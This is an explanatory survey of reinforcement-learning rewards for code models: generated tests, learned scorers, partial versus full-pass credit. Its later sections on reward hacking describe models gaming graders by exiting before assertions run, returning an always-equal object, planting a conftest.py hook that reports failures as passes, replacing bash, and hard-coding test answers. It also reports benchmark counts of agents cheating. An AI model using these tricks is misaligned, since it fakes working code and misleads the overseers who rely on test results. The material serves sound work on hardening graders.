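Training with stronger tests had mixed results. Adding both kinds of test raised the solve rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on DMC-Optim's own test problems from 43.5% to 46.9%, a gain larger than the variation Chambon and colleagues measured between repeated runs. But those problems were graded with the same kind of new tests. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on the original tests solved 44.2%, and those trained with various combinations of added tests solved 42.1% to 43.1%. Two 32-billion-parameter models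 also did slightly worse with added tests.

These differences are within the uncertainty of a benchmark with only about 300 problems. The LiveCodeBench scores also wouldn't reflect gains in speed, because Chambon and colleagues graded the programs without time limits. When they compared typical correct programs for the same problem, those from models trained with added tests were faster in 57% to 73% of cases, so these models had apparently learned some efficiency. Training with the speed tests took about 25% longer.

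### Tests built from wrong programs

HardTests prompts a model to come up with flawed programs and then write inputs that make them fail. Fu and colleagues do something similar for Klear-CodeTest, a set of 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each. Their model reads a correct solution, estimates how many steps it takes, and works out which slower methods would exceed the time limit. It then writes one generator for 80 inputs meant to make those methods time out, and another for 20 boundary cases.

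The instructions include contest setters' usual tricks. For trees, the instructions suggest a single chain, a star, and a binary tree in which a chain replaces every node. For text problems, they suggest strings made almost entirely of the letter a, and for factorisation, powers of two.

Fu and colleagues run two known solutions on each input within the problem's time and memory limits, and keep the input if the outputs agree. This removes many inputs with several valid answers. They don't use a validator program, and like AlphaCode's check, theirs can let invalid inputs through.

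They report that their tests accept 91.4% of correct programs and reject 87.8% of wrong ones. They labelled a program correct only if it passed the public tests, the original generated tests and their own, so every suite should accept 100% of the correct programs. This makes the reported figures hard to interpret.

Qwen3-4B solved 54.1% of LiveCodeBench problems before training, 57.3% after training with the original tests and 59.1% after training with the new ones. Fu and colleagues filtered the problems separately for each run, so the tests may not be the only difference. They also removed problems whose only public test appears in the problem statement, because the model could earn the reward by hard-coding that test's expected output.

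Imagined mistakes may differ from those that a model actually makes, and the latter change during training. Xu and colleagues therefore train one model both to solve problems and to write tests against its own recent programs. The training has two stages:

1. The model earns a reward of 1 for a test if a known correct solution produces the expected output that the model wrote. Copying an example from the problem statement earns nothing.
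2. The model sees one of its own wrong programs. It earns a reward of 1 only if the correct solution passes the test and the wrong program fails it.

The first stage is necessary because a weak model almost never meets both conditions of the second, so it would get no reward for long periods. But the first stage alone rewards trivial tests. Xu and colleagues switch to the second when about 75% of the model's tests are right.

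They use the generated tests to choose among several programs after training, by picking the one that passes most tests. Suppose there are N candidates, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests. Let α be the probability that a test has a wrong expected output, and δ the probability that a test has the right output and exposes a given wrong program, taking the program that is hardest to expose. If δ is larger than α, then

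$$P(\text{choosing a wrong program}) \le (N-1)\, e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

With 32 candidates and a difference of 0.2 between δ and α, about 400 tests bring this limit below 1%. Xu and colleagues' main experiment used 32 tests, which would be too few for any guarantee. Choosing a candidate this way still raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench from 37.0% to 48.8%.

If the program that passes the most tests is selected, a correct program can fail several wrong tests and still come first. With a pass-all reward, a correct program loses the reward if even one test is wrong. This may be why Xu and colleagues still use only the dataset's own tests to reward solutions.

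*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used generated tests as a reward. It trained a test writer on wrong programs that its earlier tests had missed. For each test, another model wrote ordinary solutions until one passed that test but failed the human-written tests, and the test writer was then trained to catch that program. A small model trained with rewards from this test writer solved more problems than one whose rewards came from an untrained test writer.

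The experiment also showed a trade-off between finding bugs and giving the right expected output. When Li and colleagues directly rewarded inputs that break wrong programs, 62.6% of the inputs did so, but only 44.7% of the expected outputs were right. When they rewarded only tests that did both, 47.5% of the inputs broke wrong programs and 67.7% of the expected outputs were right. Either way, about 30% of the tests were correct and exposed the bug. Inputs that break programs are often unusual cases, and the test writer has trouble working out the right outputs for them too.

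Li and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter test writer got 74.4% of the outputs right. If its errors were independent, all the outputs would be correct in about 5% of ten-test suites. A pass-all reward would then be nearly useless, and Li and colleagues used the share of passed tests instead. The three rebuilt suites avoid this problem by having a model write only the inputs or their generators and running known solutions to get the outputs. That works only for problems that already have solutions.

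### CodeScaler: a learned scorer in place of tests

Another proposal is to stop running tests during training. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network to score a program by reading it alongside the problem.

The scorer learns from pairs of programs for the same problem, one that passed every test and one that failed at least one. Zhu and colleagues collected the pairs from an ordinary GRPO run on 24,000 problems with verified tests. They also included correct solutions to other problems as bad examples, so that the scorer doesn't simply favour good-looking code. If r(c) is the score of program c, training adjusts the scorer to make this probability high for the better program c⁺ and the worse program c⁻:

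$$P(c^+ \text{ is better than } c^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(c^+) - r(c^-))}}$$

The scorer may give a high score to plausible code that doesn't parse, so Zhu and colleagues check the syntax first and give invalid code a reward of 0. Raw scores can be negative, which would leave some valid programs with a lower reward than invalid code. To prevent this, they convert each score r to ln(1 + eʳ), which is always positive.

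They compared this reward with a pass-all reward on the same 24,000 problems. The figures are averages over four benchmarks:

| Base model | Untrained | Pass-all reward | CodeScaler | Gain over pass-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.96% | 37.01% | 38.56% | 1.55 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.79% | 39.12% | 43.35% | 4.23 points |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to more detailed feedback. A scorer nearly always ranks one program above another, so even a group of eight failed programs produces an update.

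Giving wrong programs different scores is also risky, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a tiny difference in score can have a large effect. Suppose all eight programs in a group are wrong, seven score 0.10 and one scores 0.12. The last gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct program would get in a group of eight graded by perfect tests. The update helps if that program scored higher because it is closer to a solution, but if it scored higher because of its style, the model learns to write wrong programs in that style. The model can also discover code that the scorer overrates, and no tests are run that would reveal the error.

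Other scorers did worse than tests. With the 8-billion-parameter model, training with the general-purpose scorer Skywork gave 29.33%, and training with AceCodeRM, a scorer made for code, gave 33.19%, compared with 37.01% from running tests. In a larger experiment, with 44,000 problems, training with Skywork eventually collapsed, and Zhu and colleagues had to report its best result from before the collapse. Training with CodeScaler reached 39.60% in that experiment, about one point more than with the original 24,000 problems.

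That larger run needed no tests for its new problems, which is the method's main attraction. But the scorer was trained on test verdicts from the first 24,000. If those tests accepted slow or wrong programs, the scorer learned to score such programs highly, and the new problems have no tests that would reveal the error.

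## Rewarding a full pass or a share of the tests: a controlled comparison

A learned scorer can rank programs that all fail, but counting the tests each one passes is simpler. A *pass-rate reward* is the number of tests a program passes divided by the number in the suite, so a program that passes 45 of 50 tests earns 0.9, while a pass-all reward would give it 0. Several teams adopted this reward or a variant of it, with little evidence on how it compares with a pass-all reward.

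### The case for partial credit

On a hard problem, often none of the sampled programs passes every test, so a pass-all reward gives the model nothing to learn from. Suppose eight programs pass 0, 0, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30 and 45 of 50 tests. With a pass-rate reward, GRPO gives the best program an advantage of +1.96 and the two worst −1.18, so the model learns to write programs like the best one.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) argues for partial credit when training small models, which rarely pass a full suite. Among open models' failed programs on APPS-style problems, about 60% printed the wrong output and about 25% printed nothing. If the reward depends only on tests, a program that computes the right answer but forgets to print it gets the same 0 as one that doesn't parse. The paper's reward therefore gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without crashing and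 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This is generous, since a program that prints one arbitrary word gets 0.6.

Their evidence is thin, and in a pilot on 20 problems the best model passed at least one test on only one problem. A follow-up by Sijwali and Saha (2026), *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models*, used 100 problems and a 1.3-billion-parameter model. When training began with a pass-all reward and moved to partial credit, 63% of programs had valid syntax and the model passed at least one test on 9% of the problems. With partial credit from the start, only 27% of programs had valid syntax, which is surprising because partial credit directly rewards valid syntax. Training with the pass-all reward alone left the model worse than before reinforcement learning.

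### PRIME, MiMo and DELTA

PRIME, the method that rewards intermediate steps, also uses partial credit for code. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that a reward given only for the final result wastes samples and doesn't show which steps mattered. Their method adds a learned reward for each token, but it still needs a score for the finished program. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), that score is the share of tests the program passes. PRIME's results don't show the separate effect of this score because the method combines it with the token rewards.

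Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) weights tests by difficulty, an idea taken from the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for solving easier parts of a problem. Several models write many solutions to each problem, and *MiMo* groups the tests by how often those solutions pass them. Each group is worth a number of points, awarded under one of two schemes. The *strict* scheme awards a group's points only if the program passes every test in that group and in all easier groups. The *soft* scheme divides a group's points equally among its tests and awards a share for each test passed.

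The schemes can rank the same two programs in opposite orders. Suppose a suite has six easy tests worth 0.2 in total, three medium ones worth 0.3 and one hard one worth 0.5:

| Program | Pass-all | Pass rate | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only the hard test | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fails only one easy test | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.97 |

If the hard test is a large input, the first program may need a different algorithm, while the second may have missed only one special case. In that case, the soft scheme favours the second program, which is easier to repair, and the strict scheme favours the first.

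The most striking result in favour of partial credit comes from DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small programming language for a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of problems, the factory must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed these problems even with 128 attempts at each.

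The model learned nothing with a pass-all reward. With a pass-rate reward, its scores rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but almost no program passed every test. One possible reason is that partial credit is easy to earn here. If half the robots in a test suite should be accepted, a factory that accepts every robot earns 0.5.

Sun and colleagues then used the pass-rate reward only as a warm-up and switched to pass-all. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed, and then the solve rate suddenly rose to almost 100%. Each step used 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have given the model about 35 passing programs to learn from over those 450 steps. The warm-up had apparently raised the chance of success only slightly, from practically zero.

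The same method failed on a harder family of problems from the same game, where the pass rate rose a little but no program passed every test. Training on related problems can also replace the warm-up. After training on a family about matching colour patterns, the model learned to solve the target family, but training on an equally difficult family about comparing numbers didn't help.

### The Nanjing experiment

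Researchers at Nanjing University compared the two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, published in May 2026, using pairs of training runs that differed only in the reward. They trained on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench and tested on 403 newer ones. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem. That is about 14 passes through the training set and nearly 800,000 programs.

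The comparison used GRPO with three base models. One of these was also trained with *RLOO* (reinforce leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group from each program's reward and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, a program that scores 0.02 higher than the other seven, which all score the same, gets an advantage of +0.02 from RLOO and +2.65 from GRPO.

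The results are given as *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. If c of n sampled programs pass, the estimate for one problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If a model solves a problem in 4 of 16 samples, its pass@1 on that problem is 25%, its pass@4 is 73% and its pass@16 is 100%. Across a set of problems, pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves them, while pass@16 measures how many it solves at least once in 16 samples. If partial credit teaches a model to solve harder problems, pass@16 should rise.

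| Base model and method | Pass@1, pass-all | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, pass-all | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Pass@1 is nearly the same in three of the four comparisons and higher with the pass-all reward in the fourth. Pass@16 is about two points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four, but that is only about eight problems, and no single comparison is conclusive. In the first row's comparison, 15 test problems were solved only by the model trained with the pass-all reward and 8 only by the model trained with the pass-rate reward. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. Still,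 nothing here suggests that partial credit helped the model solve harder problems.

The results were similar on the training problems. The two models in that comparison solved the same 2,650 problems and failed the same 774. Only one model solved each of the remaining 97, which were split almost evenly between the two.

Partial credit sped up early training with GRPO, but the pass-all run caught up. With RLOO the early lead was much smaller, probably because RLOO doesn't magnify small differences in score.

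The researchers also tried two variants with the DeepSeek model and GRPO. One gave harder tests more weight, as MiMo does, and reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. MiMo's developers haven't published every detail of their scheme, so this variant only approximates it. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 steps and pass-all for the remaining 512, much like the DELTA recipe. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as using pass-all throughout.

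### Does an update make a correct program likelier?

One explanation would be that the pass rate adds little information because programs tend to pass or fail all tests together. The Nanjing researchers ruled this out. Among groups whose rewards weren't all equal, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. The model was getting plenty of feedback, so they examined where it led:

1. They took a model from early in a pass-rate run and selected problems on which none of its 16 programs passed every test.
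2. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write solutions to these problems, and kept the 392 problems for which one of its solutions passed every test.
3. They calculated how likely the model in training was to write that known solution.
4. They made one small GRPO update from the model's own 16 programs and calculated the likelihood again.

If θ stands for the model's parameters before the update and θ′ for those after it, the probe measures

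$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x),$$

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the known solution y_full for problem x. A positive Δ means that the update made this solution more likely.

With the pass-rate reward, Δ was close to zero, so the reward barely made the known solution likelier, even though these are the problems where partial credit is supposed to help. A pass-all reward would have given exactly zero, since all 16 programs failed. When the researchers added a reworded copy of the known solution to the group, Δ became clearly positive with either reward.

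That last result is a useful but easy check that the probe can detect progress, because the added program closely resembles the solution being measured. The probe also follows only one solution per problem, so it would miss any update that made other correct programs more likely without affecting that one. It would also miss progress that builds up over hundreds of steps, as progress did in DELTA.

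The researchers then repeated the update with each of the 16 programs separately. In many groups, some programs made the known solution more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled out.

### A slow program and a nearly right one

In one of their examples of this, the task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. For the grid `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]`, the answer is `[[24, 12], [8, 6]]`.

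A tempting method is to multiply everything together once and then divide by each number in turn:

```python
def by_division(grid):
    total = 1
    for row in grid:
        for x in row:
            total *= x
    return [[total // x % 12345 for x in row] for row in grid]
```

This is right for small grids of positive numbers, but `total` keeps growing. For 100,000 numbers of nine digits each, `total` has about 900,000 digits, and the program has to divide it 100,000 times. Taking remainders along the way would keep it short, but then the division would no longer give the right answer.

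A good solution avoids division. It keeps one running product of the numbers before each position and another of the numbers after it, and takes remainders throughout. Here is such a program with a small mistake:

```python
def by_running_products(grid):
    flat = [x for row in grid for x in row]
    before, after = [1], [1]
    for x in flat:
        before.append(before[-1] * x % 12345)
    for x in reversed(flat):
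        after.append(after[-1] * x % 12345)
    after.reverse()
    p = [before[i] * after[i] % 12345       # should be after[i + 1]
         for i in range(len(flat))]
    m = len(grid[0])
    return [p[i:i + m] for i in range(0, len(p), m)]
```

The wrong index includes each number in its own product, so the program returns 24 in all four places and fails almost every test. Changing that index fixes the program, while the division program needs a new method.

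In the researchers' example, a program that divided huge integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. A program that used running products was closer to the right method but had a wrong index, and it passed fewer. Suppose the division program scores 0.84, the running-product program scores 0, and six other programs score 0.40. GRPO then gives the division program an advantage of +2.07 and the running-product program −1.93. The update therefore teaches the model to divide and to avoid running products, when it needs to learn the reverse.

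To find out how common this is, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the known solution. They counted a program as helpful if it used much the same method and had a repairable bug. They counted it as harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow, or relied on shortcuts such as hard-coding, which a pass-rate reward credits even if they pass only some of the tests. In 225 of the 392 groups (57%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

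That figure probably overstates the problem. In a group of 16, one misjudged program of each kind is enough to count as a conflict, even if the reward ranks most of the others sensibly. The result also depends on the judge and its instructions. With other instructions, or with GPT-5.4 as the judge, between 21.5% and 42% of groups had a conflict. Hiding the pass rates from DeepSeek-R1 was enough to lower the figure to 42%.

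Comparing the best program of each kind gave more stable results. Among the 318 groups with both kinds, the best harmful program outscored the best helpful one in 36.5%, and with the other judges and instructions the share ranged from 29% to 37%. The pass rate therefore ranks the best helpful program at least as high as the best harmful one in most groups, but it is wrong often enough to waste much of the update.

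### Too many easy tests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in the plain pass rate and tried to fix it. In *Beyond Binary*, they trained Qwen3-8B on problems from the TACO dataset, allowing up to four attempts per problem with feedback between attempts. With a pass-all reward, rewards were identical within 60% to 70% of groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups.

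They argue that easy tests dominate the pass rate because there are so many. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were ones that the untrained model already passed over 80% of the time. Suppose a suite has 95 easy tests and 5 hard ones. A program that passes only the easy tests scores 0.95. A program that passes all the hard tests but fails 10 easy ones because of a small mistake scores 0.90, so training favours the first program.

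Their method, VeRPO, gives each test a weight that depends on ρ, the share of the model's programs that pass it:

$$w = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho}}{N(\rho) + \delta}$$

Here N(ρ) is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, α sets how strongly the reward favours hard tests, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by N(ρ) makes the 95 easy tests together count about as much as one test, and likewise the 5 hard ones. The numerator then gives the hard tests more weight. VeRPO adds this score to a separate reward for passing every test.

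The table shows pass@1 for different combinations:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench v6 | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-all with ordinary GRPO | 30.50% | 31.61% |
| Pass rate only | 29.64% | 29.41% |
| Reweighted tests only | 31.14% | 37.62% |
| Full pass only, with VeRPO's other changes | 30.64% | 34.68% |
| Full pass plus pass rate | 32.00% | 35.75% |
| Full pass plus reweighted tests (VeRPO) | 33.07% | 40.44% |

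The plain pass rate does slightly worse than pass-all, as in the Nanjing result. VeRPO beats ordinary GRPO by 8.83 points on the Codeforces problems, but about 3 of those points come from not dividing by the standard deviation and from giving smaller rewards to solutions that take more attempts, neither of which involves partial credit. Reweighted partial credit accounts for the other 5.76 points and for most of the gain on LiveCodeBench. When the model had only one attempt per problem, the average gain across six benchmarks was 1.26 points.

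This may not contradict the Nanjing team's failure with reweighted tests. That team fixed the weights before training and had no separate reward for a full pass, whereas VeRPO recalculates the weights from each group as the model improves.

### Partial credit when tests are wrong

The strongest case against a pure pass-all reward has little to do with hard problems. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, published in August 2026, start from the fact that some generated tests are wrong, so a pass-all reward can reject correct programs. Their stepwise reward is:

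| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes every test | 1.1 |
| Passes some tests | One tenth of the pass rate |
| Passes no test | −0.1 |

A program that passes 199 of 200 tests gets a reward of just under 0.1, far less than the 1.1 for a full pass. So in a group where one program passes everything, the advantages are almost the same as with a pass-all reward.

Multiplying the pass rate by one tenth makes no difference in a group where every program passes some tests but none passes all. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also ten times smaller, so the advantages are the same as with a plain pass-rate reward. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues got similar results with factors from 0.05 to 0.20, but clearly worse ones with a factor of zero.

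Suppose one of 200 tests has the wrong expected output. In a group of eight programs, two are correct and pass the other 199 tests, and six are wrong and pass 100. With a pass-all reward, all eight score 0. With the stepwise reward, the correct programs get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58, the same as with perfect tests and a pass-all reward. The stepwise reward can't help if a wrong program makes the same mistake as the bad test and passes all 200, because that program earns 1.1.

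Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with both rewards on three sets of tests. They used the existing tests of CodeContests+, their own new tests, and the new tests without the validator programs that remove invalid inputs:

| Tests | LiveCodeBench, pass-all | LiveCodeBench, stepwise | Codeforces, pass-all | Codeforces, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41% | 66.30% | 35.56% | 37.74% |
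| New tests | 67.84% | 68.39% | 38.47% | 38.50% |
| New tests without validators | 66.02% | 67.21% | 35.91% | 38.15% |

The stepwise reward scores higher in all six comparisons. It gains most on the unvalidated tests and least on the validated new ones, as expected if it mainly softens the effect of bad tests. But the gains on LiveCodeBench are only 0.55 to 1.19 points, or a few problems, and Zhang and colleagues report one result per setting. Most of their headline 3-point improvement comes from the new tests rather than the reward.

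The validators rejected about 30% of the generated tests, and a manual check found that about 10% of the tests they accepted were also invalid. If these invalid tests were spread evenly over the problems and correct programs failed every one of them, only about 1.5% of suites with 40 tests would contain none, and programs would almost never earn a pass-all reward. But training with that reward worked well, so the invalid tests must be concentrated in some of the problems, or many of them must be harmless, for example because correct programs happen to give the expected output on an invalid input.

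### Different problems and different tests

Both experiments that directly tested the plain pass rate as the whole reward found no reliable advantage over pass-all. The improvements came from rewards that still give extra reward for a full pass, or that switch to pass-all later, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

The DELTA result and the Nanjing two-stage run are harder to reconcile, because both used a pass-rate warm-up followed by a pass-all reward. Their results probably differ because of the choice of problems. All 742 training problems in the DELTA family need the same trick, so one success helps with the rest. LeetCode and LiveCodeBench problems need many different methods, so a rare success on one helps little with the next. The Nanjing models could also solve many of their problems from the start, so they always had some full passes to learn from.

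Zhang and colleagues kept only problems that their model solved in 20% to 90% of attempts. Even at 20%, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 83% of the time, so a lack of full passes can explain only part of their gain. Faulty tests are a better explanation. In the Nanjing experiment, reference solutions had confirmed the LeetCode tests, so a program that failed one was probably wrong. With less reliable tests, a program that passes 199 of 200 may well be correct, in which case it should be rewarded.

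None of these papers tested that explanation directly. The run without validators comes closest, but removing validators changes which inputs the tests contain as well as how many are invalid. A cleaner experiment would be to corrupt a known share of a reliable suite's expected outputs and train several times with each reward.

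## Anthropic's coding environments: programs that pass without computing the answer

Full and partial credit both depend on the grader reporting the test results correctly. A program that can change the report earns full reward without computing any answers. Stronger tests don't catch such a program, because the trainer never receives their actual results.

Several recent studies of such programs build on *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), in which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding environments from the company's own production training. (An *environment* is a task together with the files, tools and grader that the model works with.) Anthropic's environments were open to three hacks, each of which breaks a different assumption in the grader: a program can end the test run early, return an object that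 counts as equal to everything, or change how the test framework reports results. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced these hacks at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

### Ending the process before the tests run

When a program ends, it passes a number called the *exit code* to the operating system, and zero means success. In Python, a failed assertion raises an error, and a program that stops because of an error exits with code 1. A simple grader for call-based tasks can therefore put its assertions below the candidate's code, run the file and read the exit code. For the exercise of finding the largest number, the file might look like this:

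```python
import sys

def largest(nums):
    return 0

sys.exit(0)

# the grader's tests
assert largest([4, 9, 2]) == 9
assert largest([7]) == 7
```

The function would fail both tests, but Python exits at `sys.exit(0)` before running them. The exit code is 0, so the program gets full reward. The grader wrongly treats the absence of a failed assertion as proof that every assertion passed.

Exiting early earns no reward from a grader that compares printed output. For the input `3 / 4 9 2`, the program must print `9`, but a program that exits at once prints nothing. To pass, it would have to print the right answer first, and exiting early would then make no difference. The truncated tests in CCFlows are an exception because they accept empty output.

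Many environments run their tests with pytest, a common Python test framework. Pytest can catch the exception that `sys.exit` raises, but `os._exit` ends the process immediately without raising one. In the comments on *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a reader describes deleting one trained model's reasoning and having it write only the final program. The model could no longer solve the problem, but all 20 samples still contained a hack. One sample called `os._exit(0)` as soon as it loaded, followed by a solution that returned `1` for every input.

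The fix is to require proof that the assertions ran, such as a message that the test file prints after its last assertion. If the message is always the same, a program can print it and then exit. A random message for each run is harder to forge, but a program that runs in the same process as the tests can still read the message from the test file.

### An object that equals everything

Proof that the assertions ran is worth little if the program controls what they compare. In Python, `==` calls a method named `__eq__`, which anyone who writes a class can define:

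```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def largest(nums):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

Now `largest([4, 9, 2]) == 9` is true, and so is every other test of this form. Writing the expected value first doesn't prevent this. For `9 == largest([4, 9, 2])`, Python first tries the integer's comparison method, which doesn't handle this class, and then calls the object's own method.

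Models also write subtler versions. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models tasks whose tests contradict each other. One test, for the web framework Django, required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in a class whose objects equal any string. In another Django task, o3 matched the order of the test's assertions by writing objects that compare as unequal until the program has checked which is smaller, and as equal afterwards.

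The repair is to compare plain data, such as numbers and text, in a process that the candidate's code can't reach. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, use a strict grader of this kind to check the verdicts of an ordinary one. It works as follows:

1. Load the candidate's solution in a separate process, without pytest.
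2. Call the function on each test input.
3. Convert the returned value to text and compare it with the expected text.

This stops all three hacks. A program that exits early fails because it returns no value. An object's equality method has no effect because the grader compares text, and the altered configuration file does nothing because only pytest would load it.

However, converting answers to text can make the grader reject correct ones. Decimals with small rounding errors fail, and a general data format such as JSON turns Python's tuples into lists. The grader therefore needs rules for each type of answer, much as a stdin/stdout grader needs rules for spaces and decimals.

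The separation must also be complete. *Steering RL Training* describes the easy mistake of defining the tests in set-up code that runs before the model's code in the same process. The model's code can then overwrite the test functions. It can just as easily read the expected answers if they are in that process, so the process should receive only the inputs.

Even a separate process may not be enough if both processes run on the same machine. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, built an environment that they expected to require real reasoning, with many tests that a model couldn't overwrite or special-case. GPT-OSS 120b learned to replace `bash`, which the test run used to execute commands, with a dummy program that always exits with code 0.

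### A configuration file that changes the results

When pytest starts, it loads any file named `conftest.py` in the test directory. Developers use this file for legitimate purposes, such as preparing a database before the tests. It can also contain *hooks*, functions that pytest calls at fixed points in the run. One hook receives each test's result before pytest records it and can change "failed" to "passed".

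A model that can add files to the directory can submit such a file along with a wrong solution. All the assertions then run and correctly fail, but the report lists them as passed, and pytest derives its exit code from the same altered results. Counting the tests that ran wouldn't reveal the tampering. The grade is reliable only if the software that reports the results hasn't changed since the grader's developers installed it.

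A common fix is to restore the test files before grading. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (2026) points out that SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug-fixing tasks, resets its own test files but keeps files the model has added, so a new configuration file remains during grading. For a contest problem, the grader can instead copy only the solution file into a clean directory. This is harder for larger projects, where a correct solution may need several new files.

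If pytest loads the solution into its own process, the solution can alter pytest's functions in memory while it loads, even when the tests run in a clean directory. The grader therefore still needs to make the comparison outside that process.

The next table shows which graders accept each program. The fourth program contains stored answers to the tests.

| Program | Assertions in a script, exit code | pytest with the model's files, exit code | Printed output compared | Returned data compared in a separate process |
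|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the process early | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Returns an object equal to everything | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Wrong answers with an altered `conftest.py` | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Stored answers | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

### Hard-coding and the DeepCoder rules

Hard-coding needs no flaw in the grader's software. This function passes the three tests of the exercise under any of the four graders:

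```python
def largest(nums):
    answers = {(4, 9, 2): 9, (7,): 7, (5, 5, 1, 0): 5}
    return answers.get(tuple(nums), 0)
```

In their own training runs, Hu and colleagues found programs that passed without computing the answer. Their strict grader accepted some programs from two Qwen models, mainly because those programs contained stored answers.

Hard-coding earns reward when the model can find out what the tests are, most simply when they are visible. It also works when training repeats a problem that has very few tests, because the reward shows whether each guess was right. Suppose a problem has one hidden test, whose answer is a whole number from 1 to 100. In the Nanjing experiment, each problem came up about 14 times with 16 programs each time, or about 224 attempts. If every attempt printed a random number in that range, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was right, and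 training would then favour the program that printed it. A program that always prints the same number cannot pass five tests that have different answers.

DeepCoder-14B, which Luo, Tan and colleagues at Agentica and Together AI released in 2025, was an early open example of a model trained under explicit rules against programs that pass without computing the answer. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, every problem needed a verified solution and at least five tests. A program had to pass all the tests, or the 15 hardest if there were many. *Open-source AI matches coding abilities of proprietary models* explains that with fewer than five tests, models learn to game them.

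The team also gave no partial credit and rewarded only a full pass. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that this was meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or solving only simple edge cases. Suppose a suite has two public tests and eight hidden ones. A program that only prints the two public answers gets 0.2 under a pass-rate reward and 0 under a pass-all reward. With the pass-rate reward, if the other seven programs in the group score 0, GRPO reinforces this program as strongly as it would the only correct program in a group.

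These rules work only if the tests are correct and some of them are hidden from the model. Luo and colleagues write that flawed or missing tests in popular datasets gave misleading rewards that destabilised training, so they kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. They trained on 24,000 problems, and their model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% before training to 60.6% after. That gain comes from the whole recipe and doesn't measure the effect of any one rule.

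### EvilGenie: hard-coding when the tests are visible

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure how often models cheat when they have the chance. The models have finished training, so the rates reflect their existing behavior.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent had ten minutes in a directory that contained the problem, a solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them, and it could edit all of these files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

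On nine of the problems, the expected output was one of several valid answers, or some test broke the problem's own rules. A correct program can fail on these "ambiguous" problems, and the results were very different from those on the other 145:

| | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded, 145 ordinary problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Heuristic, 145 ordinary problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
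| Hard-coded, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Heuristic, 9 ambiguous problems | 1 | 2 | 0 |

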